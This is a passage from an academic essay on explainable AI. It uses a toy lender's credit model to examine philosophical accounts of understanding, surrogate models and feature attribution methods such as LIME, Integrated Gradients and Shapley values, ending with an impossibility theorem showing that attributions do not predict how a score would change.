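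That conclusion doesn't follow. Identifiability concerns whether the training data determine the weights, but a lender doesn't need to infer its model's weights from the data. The program reads them from a file whenever it scores an application. Other weights might have given the same score, but the program didn't use them. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, says that the programmers of a deep neural network know all the fundamental details of how it works, yet in some sense do not know why it does what it does. Páez's objection is more convincing when applied to outsiders, such as the applicant, who cannot see the file.

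In the 2019 paper, Páez also points to randomness in how developers select data, train networks and evaluate them. But randomness in training only affects which weights the network ends up with. The later chapter acknowledges that a trained model does not behave randomly. If a system does use random numbers when it runs, its owner can record them.

Páez also argues that even someone who could see all the weights couldn't relate them to the input features, because each input's effect depends on the others. This may well be true, but it shows that the description is hard to understand, not that it is false, and Erasmus and colleagues would agree.

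Another of Páez's objections to their position is more serious. They rely partly on the philosopher Carl Hempel's account, in which an explanation must include at least one law. Hempel did not count a summary of particular facts as a law, and Páez argues that a list of one network's weights is such a summary. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, also doubt that a network is a law. If it is not, the deduction is not an explanation in Hempel's sense. One could still use it to answer what-if questions, because the weights determine the output for every possible application, including those nobody has submitted.

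The model's owner therefore has access to a true description of the computation. Schuster and Boge say that a complete description is the most faithful explanation but is too complex for people to understand.

### From outputs to causes, and back

Someone who can predict a model's outputs for all the inputs around a case can work out what caused the output in that case, given a definition of "cause". For example, if the applicant knows the lender's decision on all 16 possible applications, they can compare the decisions to find the minimal sets of changes that reverse the refusal. These sets are the causes of the refusal under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, so the applicant doesn't need to know anything else about the model. The method fails only if the causes also depend on intermediate steps, as in the program that stops after its first check.

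The reverse does not hold. The table compares the toy model with two other rules the lender might have used. Under all three, the lender refuses the applicant with four faults, and each fault is a cause of the refusal by the original Halpern–Pearl definition.

| Lender's rule | Decision if D and H are corrected | Decision if D and I are corrected |
|---|---|---|
| The toy model | Approval | Refusal |
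| Refuse anyone with three or more faults | Approval | Approval |
| Refuse anyone with two or more faults | Refusal | Refusal |

An applicant who correctly names all four causes has what Baron calls full causal understanding, but cannot tell which of these rules the lender uses or whether correcting any two faults would be enough.

A different definition can make the list of causes more informative. The modified definition gives four pairs: H and D, H and I, U and D, and U and I. From this list, the applicant can work out 11 of the 16 decisions. The lender approves the four applications that correct one listed pair and nothing else, and refuses the seven, including the original, that do not correct both faults in any listed pair. The other five correct a listed pair and at least one further fault. The toy model approves these too, because correcting another fault never turns an approval into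 a refusal, but the list doesn't include that fact, and it may not be true of a trained model.

Predicting a model well, but not perfectly, doesn't reveal the causes of its outputs either. Fleisher describes an image classifier that reliably distinguished wolves from huskies. It was responding to snow in the background, because the wolves in its training images happened to be photographed in snow. Someone who assumed that it recognised the animals would have predicted its answers well on similar images despite being wrong about their cause, but would have predicted the wrong answer for a husky in snow.

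The same can happen with a simple stand-in for a credit model. Suppose the lender's form also asks whether the applicant has moved house in the past year, and the model ignores the answer. Suppose also that in 95 of 100 past applications, the lender refused people who had moved and approved people who hadn't. A stand-in that refuses everyone who has moved and approves everyone else would match 95 of the 100 decisions. But it would wrongly predict, for every applicant, that changing this answer would change the model's decision.

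An analyst could discover this by changing one entry at a time and rerunning the model, which separates features that normally occur together. Success at predicting the model's outputs on past applications can't replace this test, because it is evidence about causes only if it continues when correlated features vary independently.

### Someone who can only query the model

Suppose the applicant can submit as many trial applications as they like but can't see how the model works. They can get the answer to any what-if question about its outputs, but it is less clear that they understand the model. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski think people can reason with external tools as well as in their heads, so they might count the applicant and the terminal together as having some understanding. De Regt's test suggests that the applicant doesn't understand the model, because the computer does the exact calculation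 for each query.

Páez argues that people who adjust the inputs and watch the outputs can form only weakly supported generalisations. In his view, true counterfactual reasoning requires knowledge of how the model works. The strength of this objection depends on the number of inputs. With four yes-or-no features, 16 queries cover every application, so the applicant doesn't need to generalise. They could notice the two routes to refusal, and so pass de Regt's test without seeing the formula. With 20 such features, a thousand queries would cover less than 0.1 percent of applications, and the applicant would have to guess the rest from a pattern.

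Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, likewise expects people to understand little when they know only which outputs go with which inputs. But she notes that background knowledge can change this. For example, a closed box that computes factorials isn't mysterious to someone who knows what factorials are.

Counterfactual anticipation, as defined here, requires the person to make the prediction rather than look up the answer by querying the model. Queries can still help someone acquire that ability and test whether they have it.

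### Simplified stand-ins

When a complete description is too complicated, Páez recommends approximating the original model with a simpler one, called a surrogate, such as a short decision tree or a linear formula. He says a surrogate only needs to be "true enough", a phrase he borrows from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Páez quotes, objects that explanations "must be wrong", because if one matched the original model perfectly, we could use it instead of the original.

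The toy model shows that a stand-in can be nearly perfect and still mislead. One scorecard gives two points each for H and U and one point each for D and I, and refuses anyone with four or more. It agrees with the lender's decisions on 15 of the 16 applications. The exception is an applicant with only a delinquency and recent inquiries, whom the scorecard would approve with two points but the lender would refuse. Our applicant would be in this position after correcting H and U.

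Any scorecard that simply adds up points for these four faults must be wrong about at least one application. To match the lender, H and U together would have to reach the threshold, and so would D and I, so all four faults together would score at least twice the threshold. But H and D together would have to stay below it, and so would U and I, so all four would also have to score less than twice the threshold, which is a contradiction. The rule "refuse if (H and U) or (D and I)" is a perfect stand-in, but as Rudin's argument implies, the lender could use that rule to make its decisions.

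Other critics have accused explanation methods of producing mere rationalisations. Fleisher accepts that stand-ins compute a different function from the original model and sometimes give different outputs. He argues that they can still provide significant understanding, as many successful scientific models do despite containing deliberate falsehoods, called idealisations. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they did not attract one another, and a well-known model of why vampire bats share food assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually.

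Fleisher's main example is LIME. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original input. He argues that the formula has the same benefits as an idealised scientific model. It is simple enough to follow, and it keeps people's attention on the patterns they care about. It can also flag features that make no difference by giving them a weight of zero, much as the gas law sets the attraction between molecules to zero.

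The argument about flagging is the weakest part of the comparison. Suppose an analyst fits a linear stand-in only to the applicant's file and the four files that differ from it in one entry. The lender refuses all five, so a formula with a weight of zero on every feature fits perfectly. A reader who took the zeros to mean that these faults make no difference would be wrong, because correcting two of them can lead to approval. Fleisher recognises that LIME's zeros hold only for inputs close to the original. But the applicant does not know how far "close" extends, whereas physicists know fairly well when the gas law stops working.

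Strevens distinguishes idealisations from ordinary mistakes. For him, setting the forces between molecules to zero in a model amounts to claiming that these forces make no difference to the behaviour being explained, and the idealisation is correct if that claim is true. Similarly, a stand-in for the lender's model may leave something out if doing so does not change the answers to the what-if questions the person is asking. The scorecard fails for an applicant who plans to correct H and U, although it gives the right answer to one who plans to correct H and D. A stand-in is therefore safe to use only if people know which questions it gets right, which someone has to find out by comparing it with the original model.

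Fleisher concedes that current methods may often fall short, since they can disagree about the same decision and adversaries can fool some of them. He claims only that nothing in principle rules out understanding through stand-ins, and that claim is convincing.

Rudin would rather avoid the problem by using a simple model to make the decisions, where one is accurate enough. One of Páez's examples supports her. Benjamin Letham, Rudin and colleagues built a short list of rules to predict strokes directly, though Páez presents it as a surrogate. It was about as accurate as one standard opaque method and not much less accurate than another.

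### Feeling that one understands

People can feel that they understand something when they don't. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski cite psychological studies in which people overestimated the depth and detail of their understanding. In Strevens's example, creationists who think a great flood formed the Grand Canyon in about a year undoubtedly feel that they understand how it formed. He allows that they may understand it in a narrow sense, if their story has the right internal structure, but says we almost never use the word that way.

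A simple and plausible explanation of a credit decision carries the same risk. An applicant told that a delinquency and recent inquiries were enough for refusal may wrongly feel sure that correcting both would lead to approval. An evaluator can detect this mistake by asking the applicant to predict the decision after those corrections, but not by asking whether the explanation was clear.

Agreement between explanation methods isn't a reliable sign either. Schuster and Boge consider it a good criterion for trusting explanations, but warn that all the methods may give the same wrong answer, so they also ask whether each method explains related cases consistently.

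### Understanding the model and understanding the world

Someone who could predict every decision of a lender's model might still have no idea why people default. Sullivan separates understanding how a model works from using it to understand something in the world. Her simplest example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which has two kinds of actors on a grid. An actor moves if more than 70 percent of its neighbours are of the other kind, and the grid ends up segregated. People can run the model on a computer or with coins on a checkerboard, and they don't need to follow each move to see how mild preferences could produce segregation. To explain why a real city is segregated, though, they need evidence that such preferences influence where its people live. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty".

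Sullivan argues that link uncertainty limits what we can learn about the world from neural networks more than opacity does. Her main example is Deep Patient, a model that researchers trained on the medical records of more than 700,000 people. It predicted 78 medical problems, including schizophrenia, more accurately than competing models. One of its developers said, "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work". Sullivan thinks the model can still show that such illnesses can be predicted from records alone. To explain why a particular patient becomes ill, doctors would need evidence that the model has picked out what makes a difference to the disease, not something merely correlated with it.

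Beisbart is less optimistic. He argues that to understand why something happened, people must have a correct, or at least adequate, explanation, be justified in accepting it, and be able to reason with it. A network can predict tomorrow's weather without containing such an explanation, and scientists typically don't know whether it contains one. Beisbart accepts that scientists can still use networks to find relevant information in a wider investigation, so part of the disagreement is about what it means for a network to "provide" understanding.

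For a credit model, the link would have to come from evidence about borrowers, such as Ganong and Noel's study of mortgage defaults.

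## How feature attribution divides a score among the inputs

Feature attribution methods give each feature a number for its contribution to one output. They try to tell the refused applicant how much each fault mattered, which a list of causes doesn't. In the toy model, s = 4HU + 3D + 2.5I, delinquency (D) adds 3 to the applicant's score and recent inquiries (I) add 2.5. The remaining 4 is harder to attribute because short history (H) and high utilisation (U) add it only in combination. The methods differ mainly in how they attribute this 4.

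### Slopes and local fits

The simplest attribution is the gradient, which lists how steeply the score rises with each feature at the applicant's values. If we let the features take values between 0 and 1, the slope for H is 4U, which is 4 for this applicant because U is 1. The slope for U is also 4, and the slopes for D and I are 3 and 2.5. For someone with low utilisation, where U is 0, the slope for H would be 0.

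Gradients can be misleading where a function is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. Moving from x = 0 to x = 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at x = 2 is zero, so x gets no credit. A lender's model might likewise stop adding to the score after the fifth late payment. An applicant with eight late payments would then get an attribution of zero for them, even though those payments raised the score a great deal. The gradient of the yes-or-no decision is zero everywhere except at the threshold.

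LIME, the local fit described earlier, looks at a wider neighbourhood. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define its explanation of a model f at an input x as the simple formula g that minimises

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g), where π(z) = exp(−d(x, z)² / σ²).

The sum runs over the altered copies z, and the squared term is the error of g on one of them. The width σ sets how fast the weight π shrinks as a copy's distance d from x grows, and Ω penalizes complexity, for example by limiting the number of features in g. When g is linear, its coefficients are the attribution.

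In the toy model, changing only the width can change which faults rank as most important. Suppose an analyst fits a linear formula to the scores of all 16 applications, with no penalty and with d² equal to the number of corrected faults. D gets 3 and I gets 2.5 at any width σ. H and U each get 4/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)), which is about 3.9 when σ is 0.5, 2.9 when it is 1 and 2.2 when it is 2. H and U are therefore the two most important faults when σ is 0.5 and the two least important when it is 2.

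Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear formula if the model is highly non-linear even near the input. They suggest measuring how well g fits the altered copies and reporting the result to the user. A good fit still depends on which alterations the analyst allows. For images, LIME greys out patches of the picture, and Ribeiro and colleagues note that greying out patches could never explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro".

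### Dividing the whole difference

The four slopes add up to 13.5, but the applicant's score is only 9.5 above that of the reference applicant, who has no faults. Some researchers think attributions should add up to the difference they are meant to explain. They start from axioms, which are properties that any attribution should have, and look for methods that satisfy them. Sundararajan and colleagues took this approach because they could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or an unnatural test input.

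Two axioms matter most here. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, define them roughly as follows:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to the model's output for the input minus its output for the reference, or minus its average output if the reference is a set of inputs.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions of one feature each, every feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

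Other authors use a broader version of linearity, under which a feature's attribution in a sum of two models is the sum of its attributions in each. An analyst can then treat 4HU, 3D and 2.5I as three separate models. If features that a model ignores get nothing, delinquency gets the whole 3 and inquiries the whole 2.5. By completeness, H and U share the remaining 4.

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, satisfies both axioms. It moves in a straight line from the reference x′ to the actual input x and averages each feature's slope along the way:

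IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα.

At a fraction α of the way from the reference to the refused applicant, every feature equals α, so the slope for H is 4α. Its average over the line is 2. The slope for U is the same, so the method gives 2 each to H and U. It gives 3 to D and 2.5 to I, for a total of 9.5. The method also solves the problem of flat regions, because the line passes through the part where the function is still rising. But it needs a model with slopes, so it doesn't work for the tree-based models that many lenders use.

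The Shapley value can be calculated without slopes. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its participants. To apply it to a model, an analyst starts from the reference and switches the features to their actual values one at a time, crediting each feature with the resulting change in the score. If the order is D, H, I, U, switching D raises the score from 0 to 3. Switching H leaves it at 3 because utilisation is still low, switching I raises it to 5.5, and switching U raises it to 9.5. In this order, U gets all of the 4 points and H gets none.

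Four features can be switched in 24 orders. D's contribution is the same in every order, and so is I's. The 4 always goes to whichever of H and U is switched later.

| Orders | H | U | D | I | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 orders with H before U | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| 12 orders with U before H | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 9.5 |

Written as a formula, the Shapley value of feature i among n features is

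φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The sum runs over every set S of features other than i. The value function v(S) is the score when only the features in S have their actual values, and |S| is the number of features in S. The factorial fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S switch before i.

Shapley proved that only this division satisfies four axioms at once. Two are completeness and the broader form of linearity. The third gives zero to any feature that never makes a difference, and the fourth gives equal amounts to two features that always make the same difference. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) relied on a closely related theorem in introducing SHAP, a set of methods for estimating Shapley values that became one of the most popular tools for explaining individual outputs.

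Estimation is necessary because the number of sets doubles with every added feature. Lundberg and Lee showed that a weighted fit like LIME's returns the Shapley values if it uses particular weights in place of LIME's distance weights. With four features, a file with one or three faults gets a weight of 1/4 and a file with two faults gets 1/8. The reference and the actual application get infinite weight, so the formula must match the model exactly on both, which guarantees completeness. Their program KernelSHAP estimates the values by running this fit on a sample of the sets.

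Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree on the toy model but not in general. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives x₁ all the credit because x₁ is the smaller number along the straight line from the reference to the input. The Shapley values are 1/2 each, because the output rises only once both numbers have switched to their input values, and each number switches last in one of the two possible orders. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring either result is "somewhat subjective".

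### Two rankings of the same faults

The applicant might also measure each fault's importance by correcting it alone and noting how far the score falls.

| Fault | Shapley value | Fall in the score if corrected alone |
|---|---|---|
| H, short history | 2 | 4 |
| U, high utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| D, delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| I, recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 9.5 | 13.5 |

Delinquency has the largest Shapley value and H and U have the smallest, but correcting H or U lowers the score more than correcting any other input. Both columns are correct. They rank the inputs differently because correcting either H or U removes the whole 4, so the right-hand column counts the 4 twice, while a method that satisfies completeness can count it only once.

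When a fault has a Shapley value of 2, correcting it alone could change the score by more or less than 2. If the model added 4 when at least one fault was present, rather than only when both were, the Shapley values would still be 2 and 2, but correcting one fault alone would change nothing. Bilodeau and colleagues prove an impossibility theorem about complete and linear attributions that extends this problem to much richer models.

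The result also depends on which output the analyst divides. If the output is 1 for refusal and 0 for approval, the four faults have equal Shapley values of 1/4, because they are interchangeable in the lender's rule for refusal. They had equal degrees of responsibility for the same reason.

### Compared with whom?

Shapley's theorem singles out one division for a given value function, but analysts have to choose that function, including the reference it uses. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that the variety of choices in use makes the uniqueness result meaningless.

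So far the reference applicant has had no faults. Suppose the lender instead compares our applicant with someone who has high utilisation but no other fault. That person's score is also 0, so the difference to divide is still 9.5. But U is now the same for both applicants, so it gets 0, while H adds the full 4 in every order. The attribution changes from (2, 2, 3, 2.5) to (4, 0, 3, 2.5), and short history moves from joint last to first. If the reference applicant's only fault were a short history, utilisation would get the 4 instead.

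The same effect occurs in image recognition, where the reference is often an all-black picture. With that reference, a black pixel always gets an attribution of zero under Integrated Gradients or Shapley values, even if the network relies on that pixel being black.

An analyst can also average the results over many references, such as all past applicants. For the part of a score that is a sum of separate terms, each feature gets its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. If 30 percent of past applicants had a delinquency and 10 percent had recent inquiries, an applicant with both gets 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 for delinquency and 2.5 × 0.9 = 2.25 for inquiries. Inquiries now rank above delinquency because they are rarer, even though their coefficient is smaller.

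Sundararajan and Najmi object that two features with the same value and the same role in a formula can get different attributions if their averages differ. Janzing and colleagues see no problem, since a value further from the average does more to explain why the output differs from the average. Their reply is convincing as long as the reader knows that the comparison is with an average applicant. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey list zeros, population averages, training examples and blurred images among the commonly used references. They conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, which researchers should report.

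### What replaces a missing feature

When the reference is a whole population, the analyst must also decide what "missing" means for features that have not yet switched. The interventional choice, also called marginal, draws their values from the population without regard to the features that have switched. The conditional choice, also called observational, draws them only from people who share the applicant's values on the switched features. In symbols, where x_S are the applicant's values for the features in S and X is a random member of the population,

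- interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]
- conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

The results are the same if the features are independent, but features in credit files rarely are.

Janzing and colleagues give an example that can be put in credit terms. A model's score equals D, the delinquency flag. The model ignores C, another flag in the file, which records contact from a debt collector. Half of all applicants have both flags and half have neither, so the average score is 1/2. An applicant with both flags scores 1, which is 1/2 above the average, and attribution divides this difference between C and D.

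Under the conditional choice, learning that C is 1 reveals that D is 1 too, so the expected score rises from 1/2 to 1. Whichever flag comes first in the order gets the whole 1/2. Averaged over the two orders, each flag gets 1/4, even though the model doesn't use C. Under the interventional choice, setting C to 1 leaves D at its population average, so the expected score stays at 1/2. C therefore gets 0 and D gets 1/2.

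Weaker correlations have a smaller effect of the same kind. Rozenfeld (2024) calculates this effect in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* for a linear model with two features, each scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. If the model ignores the first feature and gives the second a coefficient of β, the first feature's conditional attribution is (ρ/2)βx₁, where x₁ is its value and ρ is the correlation between the two features.

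Sundararajan and Najmi found that the conditional method can give non-zero attributions to features a model doesn't use. Their simple model of diabetes progression used only three of ten available features, but the method gave non-zero attributions to the other seven. They warn that an auditor could wrongly conclude that a model uses a feature it was supposed to leave out, such as a protected characteristic. The method also has trouble with sparse data. If each entry in an applicant's file, such as the exact income or balance, is unique in the records, any one entry identifies the applicant. Whichever feature comes first in an order then gets the whole difference, so averaging over all orders gives every feature the same attribution, whatever the model does.

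Janzing and colleagues defend the interventional choice on causal grounds, arguing that to find out what an input does to the output, an analyst should set that input and leave the others as they were, which is an intervention in Pearl's sense. Rozenfeld goes further and argues that the conditional choice treats correlation as causation. With two features, it averages the results from two causal assumptions, that the first feature influences the second and that the second influences the first, both of which may be false.

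Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages. To make the calculation practical, they suggested treating the features as independent, which gives the interventional values. Janzing and colleagues therefore consider the approximation right and the definition wrong.

The interventional choice also has a drawback, because it mixes values that may never occur together. Rozenfeld gives the example of a person under 16 with a driving licence. The training data contains nothing like this, so the model's output may be arbitrary, but that output still affects the attribution. Rozenfeld regards this as a practical problem that analysts can often reduce, rather than a flaw in the concept.

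Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think interventional and conditional Shapley values suit different purposes. As an example of being true to the model, they trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on LendingClub loans. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and reset up to ten of them to their averages, in order of rank. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one.

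That result was almost inevitable because the log-odds in a logistic regression are a weighted sum of the features, so a feature's interventional value is exactly the change in log-odds from resetting it to its average. The experiment confirms that the conditional method gives credit to features the model hardly uses. It doesn't show that interventional rankings identify the most effective changes when features interact, and in the toy model they fail to do so.

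For the second purpose, Chen and colleagues used real gene-activity data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40, because it gave credit to genes that the model had dropped in favour of correlated ones. Spreading credit helps when the model is only a tool for studying biology, but the applicant's question is about the lender's model itself, so the interventional choice is better here.

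### What an attribution claims

Different methods often produce different attributions for the same output. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Shanklin and colleagues point out that testing which explanation is more faithful, meaning which represents the model's behaviour for that input more accurately, requires interpreting each one as a definite claim, and that the numbers alone don't determine which claim. A reader can take them as a prediction of how far the score will change, a ranking of the features, or a way to pick out the few that matter most.

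Three common measures of faithfulness test different claims. In the formulas, φ is an attribution, x is the actual input and R is a set of selected features, usually the ones with the highest attributions.

- Infidelity = E[(φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²]. Here I is a random change to the inputs and φ·I is the fall in the score that the attribution predicts for it. Lower is better.
- Sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept). A low value means that the selected features almost produce the score by themselves. Lower is better.
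- Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed). A high value means that the score depends heavily on the selected features. Higher is better.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Their proof uses a specially constructed score, but the effect also appears in the toy model. The table compares three attributions from earlier in this section. Infidelity is the average over the four single corrections, R contains the two features with the highest attributions, and a removed feature becomes 0. The table uses the score to calculate sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which normally use the probability of the predicted class.

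| Attribution (H, U, D, I) | R | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of single corrections (4, 4, 3, 2.5) | H, U | 0 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Shapley values, reference with no faults (2, 2, 3, 2.5) | D, I | 2 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Shapley values, reference with high utilisation (4, 0, 3, 2.5) | H, D | 4 | 6.5 | 7 |

Each measure has a different winner because the measures assess different properties. Measurement error plays no part, since every number in the table is exact. Two of the measures, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, correspond to ideas about causation from the Halpern–Pearl framework. D and I, the pair that scores best on sufficiency, are enough for refusal whatever the other entries are. H and D, the pair that scores best on comprehensiveness, form one of the four causes under the modified definition, and correcting both leads to approval.

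The ranking by infidelity can reverse if the analyst chooses different changes. If the only change is to correct all four faults at once, the score falls by 9.5. Both sets of Shapley values predict this exactly, so their infidelity is 0. The single-correction effects predict a fall of 13.5, so their infidelity is 16.

Some researchers have concluded from such conflicts that certain faithfulness metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Shanklin and colleagues quote this phrase, but their own view is that faithfulness is one requirement that leaves several details open. An evaluator has to specify the explanation's claim, which alternative inputs it covers and how to combine the results, and justify those choices by the explanation's purpose. On this view, calling an attribution "faithful" is not very informative unless the evaluator names the test. For example, an applicant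 who wants to know which single correction would lower the score most should look for low infidelity on single corrections rather than a high sufficiency rating.

### Keeping the interactions visible

Much of the difficulty comes from splitting a joint effect into separate numbers for H and U. In *Aumann-SHAP*, Belahcen and Mussard (2026) first calculate the joint effects, which they call pots. The pot for a single feature is the change from switching it alone. The pot for a pair is the change from switching both, minus the changes from switching each alone. Starting from the reference applicant, the pot for H and U is 4 − 0 − 0 = 4. The single-feature pots for D and I are 3 and 2.5, and all other pots are zero.

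The Shapley value divides each interaction's effect equally among the features involved. Belahcen and Mussard object that an equal split ignores how the interaction builds up as the features change. They divide each feature's change into small steps, calculate a Shapley value for every step, and add up the values for each feature. As the steps get smaller, these totals approach the Integrated Gradients attributions.

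The two splits differ only if the inputs enter the interaction term in different ways. Suppose H and U could take intermediate values and the joint term were 4H²U. The equal split would still give each input 2, but very small steps would give H 8/3 and U 4/3. For the original term, 4HU, both methods give each input 2, so Aumann-SHAP doesn't change the toy model's ranking.

Belahcen and Mussard report that their method changed the ranking of features in 12.3 percent of cases in German Credit, a standard set of loan records. On heart-disease data, it reversed the sign of cholesterol's contribution in a case where they consider the equal split wrong. The choice of split evidently matters in practice, but theirs is preferable only if there is a reason to care about gradual, simultaneous changes in all the features. An applicant may well correct one fault completely before starting on the next.

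The undivided pots are more informative than either split. Starting from the refused application, correcting H or U has a pot of −4 each, and the pair has a pot of +4 because the second correction doesn't lower the score further. D and I have pots of −3 and −2.5. The applicant can use these five numbers to work out the score after any combination of corrections, and can then compare it with the threshold to find the decision. But the number of possible pots grows as fast as the number of possible applications.

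## Why attributions do not show how the output would change

Imagine a second lender whose model has no interaction between short history (H) and high utilisation (U). It scores applicants by

s = 2H + 2U + 3D + 2.5I

and, like the first lender, refuses anyone above 3.5. Our applicant, who has all four faults, scores 9.5 with both lenders, and the reference applicant scores 0 with both. The second model is a plain sum, so its Shapley values are its coefficients: 2, 2, 3 and 2.5. The toy model, s = 4HU + 3D + 2.5I, has the same Shapley values for this applicant. Integrated Gradients also gives these four numbers for both models.

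Now suppose the applicant corrects U and D. The score falls to 2.5 with the first lender, which now approves the application, but only to 4.5 with the second, which refuses it again.

| Faults corrected | First lender (toy model) | Second lender (additive model) |
|---|---|---|
| H or U | 5.5, refusal | 7.5, refusal |
| D | 6.5, refusal | 6.5, refusal |
| I | 7, refusal | 7, refusal |
| H and U | 5.5, refusal | 5.5, refusal |
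| D and I | 4, refusal | 4, refusal |
| D and either H or U | 2.5, approval | 4.5, refusal |
| I and either H or U | 3, approval | 5, refusal |
| Any three | 0 to 3, approval | 2 to 3, approval |

The lenders disagree about only 4 of the 16 possible applications, but those are the four that would get this applicant approved by the first lender with two corrections. The second lender requires three. The applicant can't tell from the attributions which lender they are dealing with.

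Both models belong to a larger family,

s = aHU + (2 − a/2)(H + U) + 3D + 2.5I,

where a is 4 for the first lender and 0 for the second. Whatever a is, the applicant scores 9.5, the reference applicant scores 0, and the attributions are 2, 2, 3 and 2.5. But the score after correcting U and D is 4.5 − a/2, which can be any number at all.

A model could give the 16 possible applications 16 unrelated scores, so there are 16 unknowns, but the applicant's own score and the four Shapley values give only five equations. If the applicant knew that the model was additive, there would be five unknowns (the reference score and one coefficient per fault), and the five equations would determine every score. If the applicant knew that only H and U could interact, there would be six unknowns, and one more number, such as the score after correcting H alone, would be enough.

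### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the problem is general. They treat the reading of an attribution as a statistical test. A reader has a yes-or-no question about how the model behaves near a case, such as "Would my score fall if I cut my utilisation by up to 10 percentage points?" The reader sees only the attributions and applies some rule to turn them into an answer. For example, the rule might be to answer yes whenever utilisation has a positive attribution. A rule may also involve chance. Two numbers measure how good it is:

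- Sensitivity: the lowest probability that the rule answers yes, among all possible models for which yes is correct.
- Specificity: the lowest probability that the rule answers no, among all possible models for which no is correct.

In medicine, these words usually describe averages over patients. Here they describe the worst case over models. A reader who ignores the attributions and tosses a coin that lands on "yes" with probability q has a sensitivity of q and a specificity of 1 − q, which add up to 1. For a perfect rule, they would add up to 2. The theorem states that if the attribution method is complete and linear, every rule has

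sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

No rule can therefore guarantee better results than the coin. This applies to Integrated Gradients and to SHAP with interventional values.

The theorem assumes that the question concerns only a limited region around the case and that the reference lies at least partly outside it. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough that a model's behaviour inside the region does not determine its behaviour outside. Bilodeau and colleagues describe such classes as "moderately rich" and say that neural networks easily qualify. Finally, the theorem assumes that features vary continuously, so the two lenders above illustrate it but are not strictly an instance of it.

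The theorem limits what a reader can infer from the attributions of complete and linear methods. Some later papers, such as Sarpong and Commey's, misdescribe it as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. In fact, SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear.

### Same attribution, opposite effects

The proof needs only additive models, in which the score is a sum of separate curves, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … . Linearity lets us treat each curve as a model of its own, and completeness then fixes its attribution:

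φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)],

where Xⱼ is the feature's value in a randomly chosen member of the reference set. If the reference is a single applicant, the second term is just the height of the curve at that applicant's value.

Suppose utilisation is now a percentage, with our applicant at 60 percent and the reference applicant at 0. The table gives the contribution of utilisation to the score in two models. The contribution changes linearly between the listed points.

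| Utilisation | 0% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Model B | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In both models, the attribution of utilisation is 2 − 0 = 2, but cutting utilisation from 60 to 50 percent lowers the score by 1 in model A and raises it by 1 in model B. We can give either model any other attribution by changing the curve only below 50 percent. If the curve's height at 0 percent were −3, the attribution would be 5, and if it were 6, the attribution would be −4. Any behaviour of the model near the applicant is therefore compatible with any attribution.

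The attributions are the same for models A and B, so a reader applying a given rule to them answers yes with the same probability, q, for both. Yes is the right answer for model A, so the sensitivity is at most q. No is the right answer for model B, so the specificity is at most 1 − q. The sum of sensitivity and specificity is therefore at most 1.

Neither model contains an interaction between features. When all features are yes-or-no, two models with the same score and attributions can respond differently to a correction only if at least one of them has an interaction. When a feature can take many values, a nonlinear effect of that feature in one model is enough to make their responses differ.

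Simple formulas can cause the same problem. Take the model x² and a reference population spread evenly between −1 and 1. The average output is 1/3, so the attribution of x is x² − 1/3. At x = 0.5 the attribution is negative, although raising x would raise the output. At x = −0.8 it is positive, although raising x would lower the output. The attribution and the slope have opposite signs for half of the population. The attribution correctly shows whether the output is above or below average, but not whether raising x would raise or lower it.

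### Tests on trained networks

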